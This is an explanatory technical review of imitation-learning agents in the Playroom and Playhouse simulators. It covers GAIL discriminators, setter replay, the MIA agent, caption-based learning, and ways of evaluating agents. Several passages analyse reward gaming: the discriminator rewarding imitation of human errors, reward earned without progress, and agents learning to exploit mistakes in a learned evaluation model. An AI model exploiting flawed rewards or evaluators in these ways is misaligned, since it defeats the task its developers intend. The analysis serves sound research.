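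The team randomly cropped each image and applied two random distortions, chosen from rotating, shearing and shifting it. A person can still recognise a duck in such an image, but the exact pixels are no longer a dependable clue. The team also trained the discriminator to match instructions to images, and multiplied the loss for telling people from agents by only 0.01. The discriminator therefore learned to interpret its input mainly through the matching task, which made it more likely to separate people from agents by what happened in the room. Even so, the team found that the agent was likely to behave badly when the discriminator began to reject human recordings it had not been trained on.

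One example suggests that the reward depended on the instruction. A setter asked the solver to put the white robot on the bed, and the solver found it and put it there. The reward rose when the solver reached the robot and again when it put the robot down. The team then ran the discriminator on the same images but changed the colour in the instruction to one that matched no robot in the room, and most of the reward disappeared. This single episode does not show how reliably the discriminator could make that distinction.

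In both versions the reward was also high at the start, while the solver waited for its instruction. People and agents look much alike when standing still, so the discriminator could not tell them apart. The reward is never negative, so an agent can accumulate it without making progress on a task.

### Agent-agent play and setter replay

The agent needed someone to give it tasks while it practised, so the team first ran two copies of it in the same room, one as setter and one as solver. Only the solver's behaviour earned reward. The setter learned entirely from recordings, through cloning and the auxiliary losses.

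This arrangement wastes time early in training, because a setter that has barely learned to speak gives instructions nobody can carry out. The team therefore introduced setter replay and used it for half of the practice episodes. The simulator rebuilds the room from a recorded episode, with every object in its original place, and replays the human setter's movements and typing exactly. The agent plays the solver and chooses its own actions.

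The agent thus practised on real human requests in rooms that suited those requests. But a replayed setter cannot react, so it will not answer a question or step aside, and it may walk into the solver's path. The method also requires rebuilding each room exactly, which is easy in a simulator but impractical with a real robot.

Training then repeated the following cycle on many machines at once:

1. Some machines run the network on human recordings, for the cloning and auxiliary losses.
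2. Others run practice episodes, half with a setter agent and half with setter replay, and record the discriminator's reward for the solver at each step.
3. One set of processors updates the agent on both kinds of data.
4. Another set updates the discriminator, using the recordings as human examples and the practice episodes as agent examples.

The reinforcement learning had a very short horizon. The team discounted future reward by a factor of 0.9 per step, at 15 steps a second, so a reward one second away counted for about a fifth as much as an immediate one, and a reward two seconds away for about 4% (both calculated from the published settings). An agent cannot learn to plan a half-minute task from a signal that fades so quickly, so it must have learned the overall course of a task mostly from cloning, while the reward corrected its behaviour from moment to moment.

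### A test on a single task

The team first tried this combination on a simpler problem. It collected 40,498 successful human episodes in which players followed an artificially worded instruction to put a particular object on the bed. A program checked which object ended up there, but the team used the result only for measurement.

| Training method | Result |
|---|---|
| Discriminator and auxiliary losses, no cloning | No improvement on the untrained network |
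| Cloning only | Put objects on the bed, apparently at random |
| Cloning and discriminator | Reasonable performance |
| Cloning and auxiliary losses | About the same or better |
| Cloning, discriminator and auxiliary losses | Best performance |

Without cloning, the agent learned nothing, even though the discriminator gave it a reward at every step. Sparse feedback was one reason to expect an untrained agent to learn slowly from human judgments, but it cannot explain this failure. A clumsy beginner is easy to tell from a person, so nearly everything it does gets a reward close to zero, and small improvements barely change that reward. The team concluded that GAIL was better at reshaping behaviour the agent already had than at building it from nothing.

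Ho and Ermon had more success with GAIL from a random start. They tested it on nine simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and making a humanoid figure walk. On the humanoid task, cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert. But GAIL needed a lot of practice in the simulator, and they suggested starting from a cloned policy to speed up training. In the Playroom, GAIL did not work without cloning, at least in the version the team tried.

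### How people rated the agents

For the main comparison, the team returned to the full set of recorded language games. People watched recordings of each agent responding to replayed human setters and judged whether it had succeeded. They rated roughly 10,000 episodes per agent. In a separate test, the same agent played both roles, and an episode counted only if raters approved of both the instruction and the response.

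| Agent | Success as solver | Success in both roles |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning only | 20.12% | 10.38% |
| With auxiliary losses | 37.28% | 23.59% |
| With auxiliary losses and discriminator | 46.80% | 33.89% |
| With auxiliary losses, discriminator and setter replay | 57.02% | 39.58% |
| People | above 90% | not reported |

Agents that lacked either images or text succeeded as solvers less than 5% of the time, so the task can't be done by guessing.

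Each addition helped, and the auxiliary losses helped most, although they involve no practice in the simulator. The order of importance is uncertain because the team added the parts in only one sequence, and a part may matter less once others are present. The team also trained each agent only twice, from different random starting points, and kept the better result on the scripted tasks. Gaps of about ten percentage points are much larger than the ratings' margins of error, which were around one point, but those margins exclude variation between training runs.

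The team describes setter replay as helpful but not crucial, which seems to understate a gain of ten points. The gain probably came partly from better instructions. In agent-agent play, the automatic check found that almost a third of the coloured objects the setter mentioned were not in the room. Replay instead gave the agent requests from people, like those it faced in the test.

Live sessions gave a similar result. When people instructed the best agent in real time, raters judged it successful in 59.01% of episodes (60.10% for instructions and 57.25% for questions). The team suggests that the slight increase may come from live setters keeping out of the agent's way.

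The scripted tasks show where the gains came from. Each score is the proportion of episodes that the program counted as successful:

| Task | Cloning without images | Cloning | With auxiliary losses | With discriminator | With setter replay | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Lift an object | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
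| Put one object near another | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Name a colour | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Say whether an object exists | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Count objects | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.85 |

The discriminator clearly improved scores on the three tasks that involve movement. On the three that involve answering questions, it raised one score slightly and lowered the other two. This fits the theory, because compounding error mainly affects long sequences of movements, and an answer may be a single word. The short time window may also matter, because a discriminator that receives one second of play has little basis for judging an answer about objects the agent saw ten seconds earlier.

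The best agent failed most clearly at counting. It scored 0.28, the same as an agent that received no images, so there is no sign that it was counting. An agent without images can reach that score by guessing, because most of the correct answers are zero, one or two. The best agent's overall success rate of 57% averages skills that range from nearly human to absent.

The agents trained with the discriminator carried out more requests than the others but were worse at predicting human actions in recordings they had not seen. This complicates testing, because prediction accuracy is not a reliable guide to how well an agent carries out requests.

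### More recordings and new combinations

The team also trained agents on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the recordings, a range of about 34,000 to 548,000 episodes. Each doubling of the data raised the average score on the scripted tasks by about the same amount. On instructions, the agent with the discriminator gained more from each doubling than the one without it.

The team took this as a sign that collecting more data could close much of the gap to human performance. But each doubling of the data brought an equal gain, so each further gain would require twice as much new data as the last. Two more doublings would require more than two million episodes, and the trend might not continue that far.

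Training on other tasks could replace some of this data. For these experiments the team used a somewhat smaller network and picked out about 73,000 episodes whose instructions contained "put", "place" or "position". An agent trained on one eighth of these, about 9,000 episodes, plus all the other tasks reached 60% of full performance at positioning objects. An agent trained on only the 9,000 episodes reached 7%. The first agent also outperformed one trained on all the positioning episodes but no other tasks. This is probably because every task uses the same skills of walking, grabbing and recognising objects, so an agent that already has them only needs to learn where to put things.

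Another experiment tested whether the agent could combine familiar features in a new way. The team removed about 23,000 episodes, which were all those in which the room contained an orange duck, whether or not anyone had mentioned it. Orange ducks also never appeared in the agent's practice rooms. Other orange objects and ducks of other colours remained.

The team then asked the agent to lift an orange duck in rooms that also contained ducks of other colours, so that picking up any duck would not be enough. The team also asked the agent to name the colour of a duck when the only duck in the room was orange. The agent did almost as well as an agent trained on the same number of episodes without this restriction.

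The agent had therefore learned "orange" and "duck" as separate features that it could combine. The team chose this pair at random and expects others to give similar results, but tested only this one. The experiment also tested a new combination of things the agent already knew, not skills missing from the recordings, such as clearing a table.

### Rewarding human errors

The main limitation of this method is that the discriminator rewards the agent for acting like a person, whether or not it completes the task, and some of the human examples are failed attempts.

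Suppose people drop a mug in one of every 20 attempts to put it on a shelf, and the agent has learned never to drop it. A mug on the floor after such an attempt then occurs only in human play, so a well-trained discriminator will rate it as almost certainly human and give it a high reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to drop mugs until it does so as often as people do. An agent that became faster or more precise than people would also lose reward, because it would be easier to tell apart from them.

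This follows from the method's aim of matching the expert's behaviour. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a paper on making GAIL more efficient, notes that the rewards GAIL learns can serve that aim but might not correspond to a true reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that the expert's behaviour is not even guaranteed to be optimal under the discriminator's reward. That reward also changes throughout training, so a high value early on does not mean the same thing as a high value later.

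In 2020 the limit was still mostly theoretical. The best agent succeeded 57% of the time and people more than 90%, so the agent could still improve a lot by acting more like them. But eliminating the errors that people make would require a reward based on whether the agent had satisfied the request. The team thought the agent was ready for this training, since even when it failed, its actions were often close to what the setter had asked for.

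## The 2021 agent, trained by imitation and vision-language matching

In December 2021 the team published its next agent, the Multimodal Interactive Agent (MIA). MIA learned only from recordings of five-minute episodes that people had played in the Playhouse, whereas the best agent of 2020 had practised in the simulator, with a discriminator supplying its reward. People who gave MIA requests in live sessions still judged it successful more than 70% of the time.

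### What the team removed and kept

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* presents the simpler training method as one of its main changes. The team removed:

- the discriminator, and with it all reinforcement learning and practice in simulated rooms
- the object-in-view loss, which needed the simulator's list of visible objects
- training as a setter, so MIA learned only from the solver's side of each recording

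MIA kept behavioural cloning and the matching loss, which trains the network to tell whether an image and an instruction come from the same episode. All of its training data could therefore in principle come from a camera, a chat log and a record of the controls. A physical robot would still need demonstrations, and the team notes that people might have to provide them by remotely operating specialised, expensive hardware.

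The network's overall design is the same as in 2020, but it processes images in more detail. It divides each image into 24 by 18 cells instead of 6 by 5, so each cell corresponds to 4 by 4 pixels instead of about 16 by 14. This makes a small object across the room less likely to share a cell with the furniture around it. MIA also reads and writes using a vocabulary of 4,000 word fragments instead of about 550 words, and can output up to 25 fragments at a time.

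### Matching images with instructions

Speech is rare in the recordings, but the matching loss uses each sentence many times because an instruction stays in MIA's input until the setter types a new one.

Suppose a setter types "lift the yellow duck" and the solver takes 39 seconds, the average time per instruction. MIA receives 3.75 images a second, so pairing the instruction with each image from that period gives about 146 true pairs. A whole episode has 1,125 images, all paired with an instruction except those from before the setter first speaks. These figures are calculated from the published rates. The team makes false pairs as in 2020, by swapping instructions between episodes.

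Some of the true pairs are poor examples because the old instruction still counts as a match while the solver waits for the next task, even if the solver has wandered away from the duck.

Computing the loss requires passing the false pairs through the image and text layers a second time, which slows training by less than 1%. The classifier is not used after training.

The team wanted the matching loss to help MIA cope with unfamiliar situations, including those caused by its own mistakes. Unlike the 2020 agent, MIA did not practice in the simulator, so it depended more on interpreting a new view correctly.

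### Eight sets of movements per image

The other major addition was hierarchical control, in which one part of the network processes images and a second part turns each result into a series of movements:

1. The agent processes the current image and text and updates its memory.
2. A second LSTM runs for eight steps. At each step, the agent chooses how to move, look and grab, and whether to rotate, push or pull an object it is holding.
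3. The simulator carries out all eight sets of movements and then sends the next image.

If $k$ counts the images the agent has received, starting from zero, the probability of the eight sets of actions is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{7}\pi_\theta\big(a_{8k+j}\mid o_0,o_8,\dots,o_{8k}\big),$$

where $o_{8k}$ is the latest observation and $a_{8k+j}$ is the set of movements at one of the eight steps. All eight depend on the same observations. The movements are open-loop, as Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Creating Interactive Agents with Imitation Learning*, put it, meaning that the agent gets no feedback while it carries them out. If the duck slips from its grasp at the second step, it still makes the other six sets of movements before it receives another image.

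Without hierarchical control, the agent receives an image and acts 15 times a second. With it, the agent receives only a quarter as many images, 3.75 a second, but produces eight sets of movements for each, so it acts twice as often, 30 times a second. Each series of eight lasts about 0.27 seconds. The rate of 30 agrees with *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, which gives 30 steps a second as real-time speed.

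Hierarchical control improved performance significantly, but the team says the reason is unclear. It offers three hypotheses:

- **More distinct images.** At a high rate, consecutive images are almost identical, but the correct actions may differ, which could make learning harder. Images further apart are easier to tell apart.
- **More varied training data.** Training can begin at any of the first eight images of a recording, so one recording provides eight slightly different sequences.
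- **Reusable movements.** The second part of the network may learn common sequences, such as reaching out and grabbing, which the first part only has to trigger.

An experiment that always started at the first image could help separate these explanations, because it would remove the extra variety but leave the rest of the method unchanged. The paper reports no such experiment. Longer memory is another possible explanation, which the team does not list. An agent that receives a quarter as many images has to carry information across only a quarter as many steps to remember something it saw a minute ago.

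Later agents kept the eight sets of movements but replaced the second LSTM with a simpler network, according to *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on that LSTM. It could still come from reusable movements, since the simpler network could learn them too.

### How often MIA succeeded

In the live sessions, people played the setter and reported whether each interaction had succeeded. They gave the agent the same kinds of requests they had given other people during data collection and did not try to make it fail.

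The paper's results section gives MIA a success rate of over 70%, which is 75% of the rate that people achieved in the same role. From these figures, the human rate must have been at least about 93%. Abramson and colleagues also report MIA's result relative to the human rate. Readers often take MIA's own success rate to be 75%, because the paper's abstract says it interacts successfully with people "75% of the time".

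The best 2020 agent succeeded in 59% of its live episodes, but this rate is not directly comparable with MIA's. The Playhouse has more rooms than the 2020 environment, and its episodes contain several tasks. The setters also judged MIA, whereas separate raters judged the earlier agent.

On the scripted tasks, MIA was best at going to objects and lifting them. It was worse at positioning one object relative to another and at counting. When the team later corrected the program that checked the counting answers, scores changed by up to 30%, so a low score may partly result from flaws in the test.

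The team also describes behaviour that no researcher had asked for, such as tidying a room, finding and grouping several objects, and asking a question when an instruction was ambiguous. The team does not say how often these behaviours occurred.

### Removing one part at a time

In 2020 the team had added components one after another, which made it hard to judge how much each one contributed. For MIA, the team started from the complete agent and changed one component at a time, a procedure called ablation.

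| Version of MIA | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Complete agent | 57 million |
| No images | 52 million |
| No text input | 56 million |
| No matching loss | 56 million |
| No hierarchical control | 66 million |
| Coarser image grid, 6 by 5 cells | 57 million |

Every change made the agent clearly worse. According to the paper, the matching loss and hierarchical control each improved performance substantially, though the text gives no percentages. The 2020 experiments had introduced the matching loss together with the object-in-view loss, so they did not show its separate effect. The new result shows that the matching loss is useful on its own, without any information from the simulator.

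The parameter counts matter because larger networks generally did better in this project, so an ablated agent might do worse only because it is smaller. Most versions are nearly the same size, and the team thinks the differences are too small to explain the results. The version without hierarchical control is larger than the complete agent and still did worse.

In later tests with recorded scenarios, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that an agent without vision did reasonably well on questions but failed almost completely at instructions. It could often guess an answer, especially to a yes/no question, but guessing does not help an agent find a duck and carry it to a shelf. A fairly good score on questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent used what it saw.

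The team also tried cutting the full image into patches and passing them directly to the transformer, a popular method of image processing at the time. This did not work as well as the residual network.

### More recordings and larger networks

The team trained networks with 5, 16, 56 and 121 million parameters on a sixteenth, an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the recordings. The 56-million-parameter network is the standard MIA, whose size the paper elsewhere rounds to 57 million. The smallest portion of the recordings contains about 17,200 episodes.

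On recordings that the team had kept out of training, more data lowered the total loss, but larger networks made little difference. The losses that make up this total behaved differently. Larger networks predicted people's movements better, but the language and matching losses soon showed overfitting, meaning that the network had begun to memorise its training examples.

People's ratings in live sessions were easier to interpret. Larger networks and more recordings both clearly improved success, and results varied little between three training runs. The scripted tasks gave the same result. The team concluded that it probably still had too little data and would do best to collect more, then enlarge the network.

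A person can't play normally with an agent that takes too long to choose its movements. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, many of the team's later agents ran at closer to half of real-time speed, and a version with 165 million parameters was too slow for any live sessions. The team could still test that version on recorded scenarios, which don't require the agent to respond in real time.

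### Learning a new object and a new verb

Abramson and colleagues also tested how much extra data MIA would need to learn the word for a new object, a drum. They first set aside the recordings whose instructions referred to a drum and trained MIA on the rest. They then added back different amounts of the drum data and continued training on the old and new recordings together.

MIA needed less than 12 hours of human interaction (fewer than 144 five-minute episodes) to reach its final level at lifting a drum and naming a drum's colour. The whole collection contains almost three years of recordings. An agent that started from scratch learned much more slowly. Learning the verb "to clear" took only about one hour of demonstrations.

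MIA could not do the task in either case before it received the new data. The team says that its agents do not generalise zero-shot (without any examples) to new nouns or verbs. This is consistent with the earlier success with orange ducks, which only required combining two familiar words, whereas nothing in MIA's training had connected the word "drum" with an object.

The two tests are also fairly easy. Lifting a drum is like lifting many other objects in the house, and clearing a table relies on skills MIA already had. Learning an action that requires a new kind of movement might take far more than an hour of demonstrations.

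### Teaching an object with captions

Several members of the team soon taught MIA about drums without demonstrations of people handling them on request. In *Intra-agent speech permits zero-shot task acquisition*, Yan, Carnevale and colleagues (2022) trained a separate network to describe images from the Playhouse, then used its descriptions to train the agent. They took the name "intra-agent speech" from human inner speech.

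The describing network, or captioning model, needed human examples, so the researchers sampled 78,000 images from the recordings and asked 80 people to describe a marked object and its surroundings in each one. The recordings contain about 2 billion images, so almost all of them still had no captions.

To learn from the other images, the captioning model writes a caption, and a second network tries to recreate the image from that caption alone. A caption that mentions the red drum on the bed makes this easier than one that mentions only the bed. The training objective for an image $x$ and caption $y$ is the right-hand side of

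$$\log p_\theta(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q_\omega(y\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q_\omega(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\phi(y)\big].$$

Here $q_\omega$ is the captioning model, $p_\theta(x\mid y)$ is the network that recreates the image, and $p_\phi$ is a language model trained on the human captions. The first term on the right is high when the caption contains enough information to recreate the image. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalizes captions that differ from the way people write. Without it, the two networks could learn to use captions that work well for recreating images but mean nothing in English.

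The researchers also tried a version in which the second network only has to pick the right image from a batch. Both versions did as well as a captioning model trained on three times as many human captions but no other images.

For the drum experiment, the researchers removed every human caption that mentioned a drum or described an image containing one, then put a small number back. With 585 drum captions, the captioning model mentioned the drum in about 70% of the images that contained one. A model trained only on human captions did so in just over 20%. The uncaptioned images probably explain the gap, because drums appeared in the background of many recordings even when nobody asked for them.

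The researchers then trained an MIA-type agent by cloning, after removing 9,344 interactions with instructions about drums. During this training, the captioning model supplied descriptions of what the agent saw. The agent had to produce these descriptions itself, which trains its speech, and tell whether a given description matched its current view, which trains its understanding of what it reads.

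The tests were lifting a drum and naming its colour, with 1,000 episodes of each. An agent trained on the 9,344 drum interactions scored just over 75% of the human result at lifting and just under 80% at naming colours. The agent that had only captions reached about 70% of those scores. With 150 drum captions instead of 585, it did about as well at answering questions and slightly worse at lifting. Its performance with teddy bears, which it had handled throughout training, did not change.

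These results qualify MIA's failure with new nouns but don't contradict it, because people had taught the captioning model the word "drum" even though the agent had no demonstrations of the drum tasks. The agent could already lift things and mainly had to learn which object the word meant. Captions of single images seem less able to teach a verb such as "to clear", which describes a change over time, and the researchers did not test such a verb.

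Captions may not save much human work either. The 80 participants spent 4,000 hours on 78,000 captions, or about three minutes per caption. At that rate, 150 drum captions take about 8 hours and 585 take about 30. MIA reached its full performance with drums after less than 12 hours of demonstrations, while the agent with captions reached about 70% of full performance. The method is more attractive when there are many new objects to teach, because the general captions need collecting only once. It is also more attractive when demonstrations are expensive, as they would be with a real robot.

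### Whether imitation was enough

*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* states in its abstract that imitation, together with self-supervised learning (here, the matching loss), is sufficient to produce an agent like MIA. This is true in that the team built MIA this way, but it does not mean the discriminator had become useless.

In the most relevant comparison, the team trained MIA on the same recordings as the 2020 cloning agent and tested it on the scripted tasks for a single room. MIA scored 20% higher on average, although the 2020 agent had also learned from the simulator's list of visible objects. The improvement must therefore come from changes to the agent and its training, such as the finer image grid and hierarchical control.

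However, the cloning agent averaged about 0.45 over the six scripted tasks, while the best 2020 agent, which had the discriminator and setter replay, averaged 0.57 (both calculated from the scores given earlier). The paper does not specify whether "20%" is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. A relative increase would put MIA at about 0.53, below the best 2020 agent, while a difference of 20 points would put it at about 0.65, above that agent. Both estimates assume that the tasks and scoring stayed the same.

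The paper also reports no experiment that adds the discriminator back to MIA. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, the discriminator and setter replay together added about 20 percentage points to success with human requests. MIA's new components may correct some of the same errors, in which case the discriminator would add less than before, but it might still have provided a large improvement. There were good practical reasons to leave it out, since it made training more complicated and rewarded human mistakes, but these reasons don't show how much it would have improved MIA.

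Imitation was enough for the team's immediate purpose, which was to produce an agent that people could usefully judge. At a success rate of 70%, a yes/no judgment can carry up to 0.88 bits of information, close to the maximum of 1. However, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that when the team continued training a later version of the agent by imitation in 2022, its success at positioning objects stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. For that skill at least, more training on the same recordings would not have brought the agent up to the level of human players.

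## Testing whether an agent did what it was asked

The team treated live sessions as the final test of an agent, but they were too slow to guide every design decision. It needed cheaper measures that would put agents in the same order as live sessions. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (May 2022), however, the faster measures often do not correlate well with live sessions. One way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ agents without ties, this is

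$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If two rankings of five agents differ only because the top two have swapped places, $\rho$ is 0.9.

### Validation loss

Validation loss is the easiest measure to compute. The team keeps some human recordings out of training and calculates how much probability the agent assigns to the actions people took in them. This requires no new human work, and the agent does not have to act.

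In 2020 this measure ranked the agents in the wrong order. The two agents trained with a discriminator were worse at predicting people's actions than the two trained without one, but better at carrying out requests. Across the four agents, the rank correlation $\rho$ between these two abilities is between −0.6 and −1, depending on the order within each pair (calculated from the published results).

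One likely reason is that the agent is only tested in situations that people reached. If it tends to turn too far and then get lost, the loss includes only the first small error. The loss also penalises an agent for choosing a different but equally good action. Suppose half the people walk round a table to the left and half to the right. An agent that gives each route a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69 at this point. An agent that goes right 99% of the time has an average loss of 2.31, although it reaches the other side just as reliably.

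The team found a similar problem with early stopping in 2021. Early stopping is the common practice of ending training when validation loss is lowest, before the network starts to memorise its examples. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* compares agents stopped at that point with agents trained for the full 5 billion time steps. The agents that stopped early always did worse, both on the scripted tasks and in live sessions.

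This is probably because the total loss combines several skills. The language and matching losses began to rise while the movement loss stayed fairly flat, so the lowest total did not mark the best point for every skill. The team also reports that some changes to the network improved its predictions but made the agent worse at its tasks.

Validation loss still helped the team notice overfitting and other training problems, but it was unreliable for ranking agents.

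The 2020 team tried another automatic comparison with people, checking whether the agent first lifted the same object as the human solver in the original episode. This measures behaviour more directly, but it can wrongly fail an agent when several objects fit the request. In the episode with the magenta table, an agent that lifted the red aeroplane would have failed because the human solver had lifted the keyboard.

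### Scripted probe tasks

In a scripted probe task, the agent acts for itself and a program checks the result. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* lists six:

| Task | Request | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Go | "Go near the X" | The agent comes within 1 metre of the target in 30 seconds |
| Lift | "Lift an X" | The agent raises an X above 1 metre without picking up anything else first |
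| Position | "Put an X near a Y" | An X is within 1 metre of a Y at any moment |
| Colour | "What colour is the X?" | The agent's first answer is on a list of accepted colours |
| Existence | "Is there an X in the room?" | The agent correctly answers yes or no |
| Count | "How many X are there in the room?" | The agent gives the correct number, from zero to five |

The time limit is two minutes for every task except "go". The team typically ran 1,000 episodes of each task, with a new arrangement of objects every time. At a success rate of 50%, this gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance has little effect on the scores, and the larger errors come from the rules.

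A test that checks answers against a fixed list of colour names penalises an agent for saying "light blue" if the list contains only "blue". Because the programmers had not anticipated every valid answer, the team did not conclude from MIA's low scores on colour questions that it was bad at recognising colours.

The lifting task uses the same height threshold for a mug and a table. It also scores zero for an agent that briefly picks up the wrong toy, puts it down and lifts the right one, although many people would accept that as a success.

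The team can correct such rules, but doing so may change the scores considerably. The change of up to 30% in counting scores mentioned earlier is large compared with the differences between agents. The four main agents of 2020 scored between 0.27 and 0.34 on counting. Even if the 30% is relative, it would raise a score of 0.28 to 0.36, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of those agents' scores.

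The four agents of 2020 rank in the same order by average score on the six tasks as by human ratings (calculated from the published scores). The team described the tasks as imperfect but well correlated with human judgment. In 2022, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* was more cautious, noting that overall scores on these tasks do not always match people's judgments of natural interactions. The 2020 agents differed greatly in ability, which makes them easy to rank, and a rough test may be less reliable when agents are more alike.

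The tasks also cover very little of what people ask for. Agents trained on the six programmed rewards did well on these tasks and poorly with people. A developer who chose agents by their probe scores alone could gradually end up with the same problem, by repeatedly keeping changes that suit the program's rules.

### Human judges, live and offline

People can judge an agent during a live session or from a recording. In 2020 the team tried both:

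| | Rating recordings | Live sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | A rater watches each episode | A setter plays each episode, and a rater watches it afterwards |
| Speed | Agents produce many episodes faster than real time, and raters can skip through them | Each setter plays with one agent at a time, in real time |
| Source of requests | Stored human episodes | Whatever the setters ask that day |
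| Number of rated episodes | About 10,000 per agent | 27,895 for four agents |
| Best agent's success rate | 57.02% | 59.01% |

The two methods gave the same ranking and similar success rates, so recordings were a good substitute for live testing on the short tasks of 2020. But the recordings left out two prompts, "hand me" and "do two things in a row", because a replayed setter can't cooperate with the agent.

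Besides their cost, live sessions are hard to compare because every session is different, and *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* notes that people may change what they ask for over time. If the team tests one agent in March and another in June, the second may do better only because it received easier requests.

The 2020 raters watched the solver's view for at most 60 seconds, starting at the setter's first message. If the solver gave a spoken answer, the recording stopped five seconds later and only that first answer counted. The team chose these limits because more than 95% of human episodes fitted within them. The limits made rating quicker, but an agent that needed 70 seconds to find a duck would fail even though the full episode lasted two minutes.

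The team's first rating tool let people draw a curve showing how well the player was doing throughout the episode. This took too long, and different raters drew inconsistent curves. The team therefore asked raters only to decide whether the player had succeeded and, if so, to mark when.

To check how reliable these verdicts were, the team collected several ratings for some episodes and compared each rating with the majority. The text of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives an agreement rate of 87.56% for human solver episodes and 91.88% for human setter episodes, but a table in the appendix swaps these figures. The table is probably right, because its columns make sense for the other agents. For example, it gives 98% agreement for a solver agent without images, which is plausible because that agent nearly always failed.

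Both figures are weaker evidence of reliability than they may seem, because each rater's vote counts toward the majority. If three people rated every episode by tossing a coin, each would agree with the majority 75% of the time on average.

Raters sometimes disagree because a request is ambiguous, since people have different ideas of "near", and sometimes because of misreading or inattention. The team did not try to separate these causes. More ratings per episode can correct for inattention, but they can't settle what an ambiguous request meant.

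### A learned evaluation model

The team also tried to predict the raters' verdicts with a neural network. This evaluation model receives the setter's instruction and 32 images, spaced evenly between the instruction and the end of the episode. A residual network processes the images, a transformer combines them with the text, and the model outputs a probability of success.

The team trained the model only on episodes between people. Raters had judged 93.27% of these successful, so a model that always predicted success would be right 93.27% of the time without having learned anything. The team therefore used equal numbers of successes and failures in each training batch, and measured balanced accuracy:

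$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(t + 1 - f).$$

Here $t$ is the share of real successes that the model accepts and $f$ is the share of real failures that it accepts. Always predicting success makes both equal to 1, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

The model scored 82.17% on human episodes but only 62.47% on those of the best 2020 agent. Additional human raters averaged 90.24% across human and agent episodes. The model did worse on agents partly because their behaviour was unfamiliar. Human episodes also usually ended soon after the solver succeeded, while recorded agent episodes continued for the full two minutes. In the images the model received, an agent's success therefore tended to come earlier and was followed by more irrelevant behaviour.

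Despite these errors, the model's predicted success rates closely followed the human ratings across many versions of the agent. A straight-line fit between the two explained 92.3% of the variation in the ratings ($R^2 = 0.923$).

The two results are compatible because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds in 57 of 100 episodes. If the model labels 18 of the successes as failures and 18 of the failures as successes, it still predicts a 57% success rate. But it has mislabeled 36 episodes, and its balanced accuracy is only 63%.

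Errors do not even have to cancel for the ranking to be right. If an agent's true success rate is $p$, the model predicts

$$\hat p = tp + f(1-p) = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every agent and $t$ is larger than $f$, a better agent gets a higher prediction. At a balanced accuracy of 62.47%, $t-f$ is about 0.25, so a real improvement of 10 percentage points would raise the prediction by only about 2.5 points. The team's trend line had a slope close to 1, so the error rates must have varied between agents. This variation preserved the ranking fairly well in these tests, but it may not always do so. An agent that often makes convincing mistakes, such as putting the wrong duck on the right shelf, could have a higher $f$ and rank too high.

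The range of agents also helped, because some almost always failed and others succeeded more than half the time. A model can separate such agents even if it can't distinguish two whose success rates differ by three points. The team trained the model only on human episodes but chose between versions of it partly by their accuracy on two earlier agents, so the good results on agents depended on some human ratings of agents.

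An early version for questions did worse. It overestimated success rates, probably because the human recordings contained few wrong answers to learn from.

The team hoped to use evaluation models to choose training settings and eventually to provide a reward, and later systems used pretrained vision-language models for similar purposes. Choosing settings and providing a reward require different kinds of accuracy. Settings can be compared by average scores over thousands of episodes, which can be reliable despite many random errors. Reinforcement learning uses the model's judgment of each episode, so it can teach the agent to produce whatever the model wrongly accepts.

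### The Standardised Test Suite

By 2022 the team had one kind of test that was quick but inaccurate and another that was accurate but slow. It designed the Standardised Test Suite (STS) to combine human requests and human judges with a fixed set of situations. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes the procedure:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The team selects moments from recorded human interactions.
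2. **Replay the context.** The simulator replays the recorded interaction up to and including the instruction.
3. **Hand over control.** At a chosen takeover point, the agent begins to control the solver.
4. **Generate continuations.** Each agent tries to complete the interaction from there, and the simulator records the attempt.
5. **Rate offline.** People watch the recorded continuations and mark each one as a success or a failure.
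6. **Rank the agents.** The team compares the proportions of successful continuations.

The 2020 raters also watched agents respond to replayed setters. The STS differs mainly in that it gives every agent the same selected scenarios and can start partway through a longer interaction. In the Playhouse's five-minute episodes, a request may depend on something that happened earlier, so the agent receives the images and text from that earlier part before it takes over.

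Testing every agent on the same scenarios removes much of the luck from the comparison. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Two equally good agents each attempt 100 requests. If each agent's requests are drawn at random, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 7 percentage points. If both agents attempt the same 50 easy and 50 hard requests, it falls to about 4 points. Random draws would require almost three times as many requests to be equally precise.

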